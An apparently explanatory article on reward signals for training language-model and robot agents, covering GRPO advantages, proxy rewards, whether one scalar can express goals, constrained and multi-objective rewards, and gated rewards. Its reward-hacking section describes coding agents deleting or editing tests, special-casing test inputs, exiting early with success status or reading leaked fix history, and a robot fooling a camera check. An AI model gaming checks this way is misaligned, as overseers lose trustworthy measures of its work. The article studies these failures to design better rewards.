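# Reward signals beyond a single scalar for language-model and embodied agents

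## What a reward signal does when an agent is trained

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a language model or a robot, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, and a person, a program or another model scores the attempt. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward signal, and it is usually one number from a function that the designers fixed before training. This arrangement has produced strong results in mathematics and programming, but the number can be wrong or come too late to be much use, and training reinforces any behaviour that raises it. Researchers have therefore built other signals: several separate scores, lists of criteria, judges that reason or gather evidence before they grade, scores for steps along the way, feedback in words, and reward functions that a language model writes and revises.

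### The basic terms, on a bug and a drawer

Two examples of agents are a language model that fixes bugs in software and a robot arm that opens a drawer. The language model starts with a written description of a known bug and a code repository as it stood before its maintainers fixed that bug. In the set-up that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the model runs a command on a computer with no internet access, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits a change to the code. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) describes training a real robot to pull open the second drawer in a plastic stack, with at most 100 movements per attempt.

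The *policy* is the model being trained. It maps what the agent observes to what it does next. For example, a language model maps the text so far to the next piece of text, and a robot arm's policy maps camera images and the arm's position to the next movement. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, also called a trajectory.

A *reward* is a number that says how good an action or a rollout was. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trains bug-fixing agents, gives a rollout 1 if the submitted change passes all the unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) and 0 otherwise. The robot also gets no reward for partial success. An extra camera watches the second drawer, which is marked with a strip of red tape, and the robot gets its reward only when the camera detects that this drawer is fully open.

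Rewards can also arrive at every step. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained a simulated arm on a drawer with a hand-written formula:

$$r = \bigl(1 - \tanh(5d)\bigr) + 2f$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the handle and $f$ is the fraction by which the drawer is open. If $d$ is in metres, the reward with the drawer closed is about 0.24 when the gripper is 20 cm from the handle and about 0.90 when it is 2 cm away. The first term becomes a constant once the drawer starts to move, and opening the drawer to about 90% gives a final reward of 5.0.

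What the policy learns to maximise is the *return*, the total over the whole rollout. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The difference between reward and return has practical consequences. Suppose the simulated robot holds the drawer at 80% open. The opening term alone then pays 1.6 at each step, so four steps of holding still bring in more than the 5.0 for finishing, at least if success ends the rollout and the discount is mild. Shi and colleagues score the *closing* of a drawer by the change from one step to the next, minus a small charge for time. Under that rule a robot that holds still loses a little at every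 step.

Designers wrote the early rewards by hand. Yu and colleagues cite a simulated walker whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. For goals that nobody could put into a formula, researchers turned to *reward models*, which are trained to assign rewards to rollouts or parts of them. The training data was commonly people's choices between two responses. For mathematics and code, many projects then switched to *checkers*, programs that decide by a fixed rule such as a unit test or an exact match with a known answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a model with rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6%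 to 77.9%.

### One GRPO update, with numbers

A training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the policy. A common choice for language models is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and compares each rollout's reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average over several rollouts of the same prompt.

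Say the bug fixer makes four attempts at one bug, and they score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the spread (the standard deviation) is also 0.5. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The two failures get −1 and the two successes +1. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the text of the successful rollouts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. Clipping limits the size of the change by removing the incentive to move a probability further once it has shifted by a set proportion in the favoured direction. A penalty for drifting away from a reference model also limits the change, though *SWE-Master* omits it to optimize the policy for reward more aggressively.

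Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent in a passing rollout ran thirty commands searching the wrong files before it found the fault, the update reinforces the useless search along with the repair.

The advantages depend heavily on how the group as a whole did:

| Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
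| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training reinforces a success more strongly when it is the only one in its group than when it is one of two. When all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) add a tiny constant to the spread in the denominator.) *World-Gymnast* (2026) encountered this problem with simulated robot tasks. The starting policy often moved the right way but seldom finished, so a reward for completion alone barely varied between rollouts, and the policy could not improve.

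Implementations differ. *SWE-Master* compares each rollout with the mean of the other rollouts in its group and does not divide by the spread, to avoid weighting updates by task difficulty. With this method, the four attempts would get −0.67, −0.67, +0.67 and +0.67. Real groups are also larger than four. Guo and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step.

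In all these versions, the reward is the only information about a rollout's quality that the calculation uses. If one of the two passing rollouts repaired the bug and the other contains code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, both get +1.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designers of a bug fixer want correct repairs, and passing the tests only approximates that, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out. The reward used in training is called the *proxy reward*, and *reward hacking* means raising it without doing better at the intended task. Known examples in coding include deleting or editing the tests, special-casing their inputs, and making the program exit early with a success status. An agent may also find the real fix in the project's later history, because builders of training tasks usually copy the full repository and reset it to an earlier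 date, which can leave that history accessible. *SWE-Master* blocks the two commands that would display it. The drawer robot might well earn its reward by dragging the whole stack forward until the red tape reaches the position that the camera checks for an open drawer.

Formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. If an agent's test-pass rate rises from 30% to 60% while its rate of genuine repairs stays at 30%, this is not reward hacking by the *Correlated Proxies* definition, because the true reward did not fall. But half of the passes are now false and would badly mislead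 anyone relying on the score, so the broader sense of the term is more useful for judging a reward signal.

Measuring the broader kind of reward hacking requires a second metric. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests that exercise features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap as their measure of reward hacking, which probably overstates it somewhat, because an ordinary bug in how two features interact would also widen the gap.

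### Where a single fixed reward goes wrong

Reward hacking is partly a symptom. Behind it, and behind a good deal of training that simply stalls, lie five weaknesses in the signal.

When a reward adds up scores for several goals, the total doesn't show how well the model met each one. Guo and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and they added the two rewards with equal weight. If each is worth 0 or 1, a right answer without tags and a wrong answer with them both total 1, and GRPO treats them identically. They also rewarded a later version of the model for the share of its words in the target language. This made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance, a tradeoff that the total reward didn't show.

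The timing of a reward also matters. If a robot is rewarded only for opening a drawer fully and has never managed it, every attempt scores zero, however close it came. *What Broke & Why* reports that bug fixing with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end was far less forgiving than the mathematics and search tasks its team had trained on before, and that the team did not succeed at it. The figures in *SWE-Master* give an idea of how much information such a reward discards. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget before submitting anything and scored 0, but 24.3% of those had already solved the problem, so roughly one rollout in twenty was a correct repair scored as a failure. The project now submits whatever the agent has when the budget runs out, and gives half the reward if it passes.

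Graders also make mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) discusses how incomplete tests let coding agents' wrong repairs through. Grading models can be much less accurate than tests. *SWE-Master* includes a model that predicts test results without running the tests. The paper reports its accuracy as 77.59% in the text and 71.64% in a table, so it is wrong on roughly a quarter of rollouts. The project uses it only to choose among finished repairs; using it as a reward in training would reinforce its mistakes. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for their reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

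A grader can apply its rule correctly and still lack the information it needs. Unit tests check the final code, so they pass a correct fix even if the agent copied it from leaked data. Only a record of the rollout would show that the agent did no debugging. *The Verification Horizon* separates this problem from ordinary test errors because the fault lies in how the agent reached the solution. The problem is more basic for robots. Shi and colleagues' formula needs the exact position of the drawer, which a simulator provides directly. Asayesh and colleagues used a real drawer and had to add a camera and a strip of tape to establish a single yes-or-no fact.

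Finally, the policy changes during training while a fixed reward stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise an improved policy, and tried retraining it on the policy's latest rollouts mixed with 10% older data. *The Verification Horizon* makes a similar point about checkers, that removing the obvious leaks before training is insufficient because better policies may find shortcuts that people struggle to foresee. Guo and colleagues used their reward model for human preferences only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in their last training stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to hacking. This limits hacking, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from the signal.

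Most alternatives to a single scalar reward still give the optimiser a number. GRPO needs one for each rollout or each step, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that preference models, AI judges and checkers all produce a single real-valued score. Using a list of weighted criteria, or a judge that runs the code before grading it, changes how the number is computed. Rewarding intermediate steps changes when it arrives, and having a language model rewrite the reward function between training runs changes who revises that function. Only feedback in words changes the form of the signal. A comment such as "the function crashes on an empty list" has no mean or standard deviation, so a method that learns from it directly needs a different kind of update.

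## What one number can and cannot express

Whether a single number can express a goal at all is a mathematical question, unlike the problem of a wrong or late reward, which better engineering can sometimes fix. The debate usually starts from the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

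### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) makes a different and bolder claim, that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together because winning requires all of them.

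This thesis is about which abilities come from pursuing a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. But Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse attitudes. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions usually don't generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) attacked this part, pointing out that weighted sums miss some trade-offs. Suppose a robot can open a drawer in three ways. A fast yank scores 10 for speed and 0 for gentleness, a slow pull scores 0 and 10, and a moderate pull scores 4 and 4. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on gentleness, the moderate pull always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. No choice of weights makes the moderate pull score highest, even if it is what the designer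 wants.

The trouble here comes from adding, though, and a scalar doesn't have to be a sum. The smaller of the two scores is also a single number, and it ranks the moderate pull first. (If the designer cares only about averages over many rollouts, alternating between the yank and the slow pull averages 5 and 5, which beats the moderate pull anyway.)

Another argument from Vamplew and colleagues is probably more useful in practice. An agent that receives separate scores can learn about each one and switch almost immediately when priorities change, which an agent that receives only a total has no basis for doing. They also contend that building general AI on a scalar reward makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

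### A task that no Markov reward captures

Testing the reward hypothesis requires a definition of "goal" that doesn't already mention reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proposed three:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some of them unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as preferring any safe route to the goal in under thirty steps

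They then asked whether a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action and perhaps the next state, can express each task. They proved that all three kinds of task include some that no Markov reward can express in certain environments.

One of their examples has two states and two actions. It could represent a robot that restocks two shelves in turn, putting out either red or blue mugs at each visit. The robot's state is just the shelf in front of it, and the colour it picks doesn't affect where it goes next. The designer wants a different colour on each shelf but doesn't mind which shelf gets which, so red–blue and blue–red are acceptable policies, while red–red and blue–blue are not.

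Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two shelves. These are the same under every policy, because actions don't affect transitions. A policy that puts colour $x$ on shelf 1 and colour $y$ on shelf 2 has the value

$$V_{xy} = n_1 R(1,x) + n_2 R(2,y)$$

Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies gives each of the four possible rewards once, and so does adding up the values of the two unacceptable ones:

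$$V_{\text{red,blue}} + V_{\text{blue,red}} = V_{\text{red,red}} + V_{\text{blue,blue}}$$

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value $v$. The left side is $2v$, so the right side is too. Neither unacceptable policy can have a value above $v$, so both have value exactly $v$ and are also optimal. A weaker requirement, that each acceptable policy only have a higher value than each unacceptable one, also fails, because the left side would have to be larger than the right even though the two sides are equal.

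The problem goes away if the robot's state includes the last colour it used, because the designer can then reward switching colours with 1 and repeating with 0, which is still a single number. A language model's state is normally the text so far, so a reward at the end can already depend on the whole text of the rollout. Silver and colleagues also let the environment, which emits the reward, depend on the full history, so Abel and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute their claim.

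Abel and colleagues tested how often Markov rewards fail by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers don't pick policies at random, so these rates are weak evidence of how often rewards fail on real tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every finite environment has a set that no Markov reward can express. This version is false, because in a world with one state and two actions, a reward exists for every set.

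### Which preferences have a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals do have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories of observations and actions. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, matches these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

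| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, a preference or indifference | Options that nobody can compare |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Cycles |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged | Limits on an average, such as a maximum failure rate |
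| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | An early action that reverses which later action is better |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a score for each whole history, and a designer could define the reward for a step as the change in that score. Computing that reward might require remembering the whole history, but the axiom of temporal indifference removes that need. The mug robot's task violates this axiom because the better choice for the next shelf is blue after red and red after blue. Multiplying a preference by a factor of zero or more can weaken it but cannot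 produce this reversal.

Whether one number can express constraints is more contentious. Suppose a company wants its bug fixer to repair as many bugs as possible while breaking other code in at most 10% of rollouts. Model A repairs 50% of bugs and breaks nothing. Model B repairs 80% but breaks something 20% of the time, so the company prefers A. If a coin flip decides whether the model runs, A repairs 25% and breaks nothing, while B repairs 40% and breaks something 10% of the time. B now meets the limit, so the company prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.

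Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since engineers routinely set maximum failure rates. The company could satisfy independence by assigning a fixed penalty to each breakage, but then enough extra repairs would justify any number of breakages, and the theorem doesn't determine whether to accept that or keep the limit and give up independence.

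Absolute priorities are easier to accommodate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that preferences without continuity can still be scored, but each score is a list of numbers. Lists are compared like words in alphabetical order, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. If any chance of a catastrophe outweighs any gain, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of safety and one for the expected reward given safety.

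Goals with absolute priorities violate only continuity, whereas constraints also violate independence. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, as a result, a problem with absolute priorities has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state (given finitely many states and enough discounting). A constrained problem may need a randomized policy, and the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. But absolute priority is drastic, because the agent would give up any amount of usefulness for a tiny reduction in risk.

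A single reward can also fail to capture attitudes to risk. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether its next reward is 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy without memory can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal indifference, and adding the first reward to the state fixes the example. Penalties on variance can also violate independence, because variance across rollouts isn't an average of scores for single rollouts.

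### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derived more usable conditions for three families of tasks. By their strict standard, the reward must rank *all* policies in the same order as the task does. A reward can always make one chosen deterministic policy optimal by giving 1 for the action that policy takes and 0 for any other, but this requires knowing the right policy in advance. Training also rarely reaches the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

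When a task has several objectives, a single Markov reward can provably rank policies correctly only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among objectives, maximising the worst of several returns, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one return subject to a minimum on another. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as a constraint that every policy already meets.

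A risk-averse person might prefer a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the money. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards generally can't express the same kind of transformation of an agent's returns, because when the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting.

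They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state. Text generation has this shape if the state is the full text so far, so a designer can take the logarithm of the score at the end of a rollout. A scalar still can't express a limit on the *average* failure rate, because the result on several objectives also holds in trees. So for language models, the serious limits on a scalar concern what the policy does across many rollouts.

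*Modal* tasks, the remaining family, depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express this task in any one environment, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. The designer would have to work out which states allow a return, and repeat that work for each new building the robot enters.

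Using more than one reward makes it possible to express some of the tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023) solved the two-state problem in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* by using two rewards and setting a minimum return for each. In the mug version, each blue choice gives rewards of $(1, -1)$ and each red choice gives $(0, 0)$. A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first return is 0 for red–red, 4.74 for red–blue, 5.26 for blue–red and 10 for blue–blue, so only the mixed policies pass. The second reward is the first with its sign flipped, so its minimum return sets an upper limit on blue.

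Miura proves that multiple rewards with thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted state-action visit counts as an unacceptable one. This may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and even an environment with four states and three actions per state has 81 deterministic policies. The thresholds also don't identify the best acceptable policy.

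*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including temporal-logic formulas and reward machines, which give the reward function a small memory. It finds none that is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Preferences that run in a circle

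Suppose a grader prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can match these preferences, because they would need $s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A)$, which would make $s(A)$ greater than itself. Giving the scorer memory doesn't fix this, and neither does replacing the score with a list of numbers compared in order of priority, because any such ordering is still transitive.

Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve a cycle of preferences. That is plausible for one person with one purpose, but training data often pools many people's choices. Suppose three graders rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each grader is consistent, yet a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A standard reward model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, fits this data best by giving all three responses the same score. It then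 predicts 50% for every comparison when the true figure is 67%, and the equal scores give GRPO no training signal.

Abel and colleagues describe preference-based reinforcement learning as replacing numerical rewards with preferences over states, actions or trajectories. Some methods that train on pairs still cannot handle cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Direct preference optimization, a popular method for language models, is one of them because it assumes that a hidden score explains the choices, even though it skips the separate reward model.

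Nash learning from human feedback drops this assumption. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then searches for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy produces each response a third of the time. Self-play preference optimization compares the policy's own responses with one another and rewards each with the share of comparisons it wins. This reward is still a single number, but it depends on which other responses the policy produces. A scores well while the policy mostly produces B, but C scores better once A becomes common.

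### When a scalar exists but is hard to use

These theorems concern whether a suitable reward exists, but finding one can still be difficult. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a reward or reports that there is none, but it needs a full description of the environment and the task. They tried it on a small grid with a goal square, a fire square and a floor on which the agent sometimes slips. They wanted the agent to be extremely cautious near the fire, and the algorithm found a reward that produced this behaviour. The usual hand-written reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. In a real kitchen, the designer would also have to assign values to minor accidents, such as scuffing a wall or dropping a fork.

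A reward that expresses the task may still be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning out of their analysis, and Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. For example, a pass-or-fail reward given at the end of a bug-fixing attempt can rank finished repairs correctly but give an agent that usually fails almost nothing to learn from.

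The reward also has to be computable. A reward of one if the bug is really fixed and zero otherwise would suit a bug-fixing agent, but no program can evaluate it in general. Designers use unit tests instead, so the policy learns to pass the tests, which it can sometimes do without fixing the bug.

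## Keeping several rewards apart

Most training runs with several goals still hand the policy one total. The designer scores each rollout on every goal, chooses a weight for each score, and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

When rewards are added together, a high score on one goal can offset failure on another. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for answering correctly, using the required format and staying within a length limit. In one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2 out of 3, and once such answers fill most of the groups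 within which GRPO compares answers, few correct ones are left to reinforce. This training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%.

A weighted sum also rules out some trade-offs altogether, such as the moderate drawer pull that scores 4 for both speed and gentleness when a yank scores 10 and 0 and a slow pull 0 and 10. Other ways of combining these scores pick different pulls:

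| Rule | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The yank or the slow pull, depending on the weights |
| Constraint: gentleness must average at least 4 | The yank in 60% of rollouts and the slow pull in 40%, for an average speed of 6 |
| Priority order: gentleness first, speed only to break ties | The slow pull |
| Gate: speed counts only in rollouts that score at least 4 for gentleness | The moderate pull |

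### Constraints with an adjustable weight

A constraint keeps one score as the reward and puts a limit on another. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to language models trained on human preferences. Their annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or harmful. One model learned a helpfulness reward from these labels, and another learned a cost, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. Training then aims for

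$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$ that the designer sets. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a weight on harm that the algorithm adjusts during training. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, each update adds $\alpha \lambda J_C$ to $\ln \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and $J_C = 0.5$, the multiplier rises by about 5%. It falls when $J_C$ is negative.

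Over three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the test prompts, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round added new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone. A more direct comparison is with training runs that replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight. GPT-4 judged that none of the seven weights tried, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did.

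The advantage in Safe RLHF more likely comes from changing the weight as the model changes than from reaching trade-offs that no fixed weight can. With a multiplier, the policy is still maximising a weighted sum at any given moment. In the drawer example, a multiplier on gentleness favours the yank below 1 and the slow pull above 1, so the policy would swing between them and never settle on the moderate pull. The comparison also tried only seven fixed weights, which is a coarse search over such a wide range.

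The limit applies to an average, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but they limited the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stronger condition. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

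Another option is to count violations. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, record a 1 for each rollout that breaks a rule and a 0 otherwise. The limit is then a permitted violation rate, such as 1% for a simulated agent that must stay off lava. But good behaviour on one kind of task can offset violations on another. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train agents to work within a stated budget of tokens, steps or tool calls. They point out that if one limit covers all budgets, a policy can exceed the tight ones and compensate on the generous ones. Their constrained methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each budget.

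### Priority orders and gates

Under a strict priority order, rollout $a$ beats rollout $b$ if

$$r_1(a) > r_1(b), \quad \text{or} \quad r_1(a) = r_1(b) \ \text{and} \ r_2(a) > r_2(b)$$

When both scores are pass-or-fail, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 already produce this order. But GRPO can undo the effect of the weights. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem are all wrong, and one of them earns 0.1 for being short. The rewards 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043, so the short answer gets an advantage of +1.73. A lone correct answer in a group scoring 0, 0, 0 and 1 would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

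In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with one reward for correct answers and another for responses under 200 tokens. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on length, its responses shrank to an average of 9 tokens, which amounts to guessing. It solved 21.3% of held-out problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone. Whether a weighting is safe can also depend on the model. When the second reward was instead for negative answers, the same weights did not harm Qwen3-4B but ruined the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

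A gate removes the payment for the easy goal on its own. In its general form, the secondary reward $r_2$ counts only if the primary reward $r_1$ reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues use this version for pass-or-fail rewards:

$$R = r_1 \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda r_2}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, which they set to 1. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a correct short one scores 1. With this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. It solved only 22.0% with an equally weighted sum and 22.2% with a Lagrangian method.

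Taking the smaller of the two scores, which rewards only rollouts that meet both goals, did just as badly, at 21.9%. Under this rule, a correct but long answer gets no reward, while a bare guess gets the full reward whenever it is right. A good gate therefore has to reward the primary goal even when the other goal is not met.

The gap was even wider in programming. Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in their tests could do. Under the equally weighted sum, 98.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs exited almost immediately and the model solved no problems. With the gate it solved 33.5%, about the same as with correctness alone. These rewards were deliberately easy to exploit, so they show how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is. Gates also give every attempt a score of 0 when none in the group is correct, so the policy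 learns nothing from that group.

### What group normalisation does to a total

GRPO loses information when it combines several goals, even when the weights are right. Suppose each group has two rollouts, and each rollout is scored from 0 to 1 on two goals. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this difference, so both groups get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and a rollout that meets both goals gets no larger an advantage than one that meets only one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version used earlier for groups of four.)

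Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the score of rollout $j$ on goal $k$, and the mean and spread come from that rollout's group. In the first group, the rollouts differ on only one goal, so the advantages are ±0.71. In the second group, they differ on both goals, so the advantages are twice as large, at ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't inflate them.

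Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In five tool-use runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. Merely dropping the division by the spread was no substitute, since the model then never learned the format. For mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a hard American competition, show separate normalisation and gating working together:

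| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward gated on correctness | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward gated on correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination beat the untrained model's accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong responses.

GDPO alone doesn't resolve conflicts between goals. If one of two rollouts is correct but too long and the other is wrong but short, each gets +0.71 for one goal and −0.71 for the other, which adds up to zero. With equal weights, the advantages also cancel when two of three rollouts meet only the first goal and the third meets only the second, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case. This helps explain why MO-GRPO, a similar method, did no better than a plain sum in Li and colleagues'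 experiments, solving 21.7% of the problems with the brevity reward.

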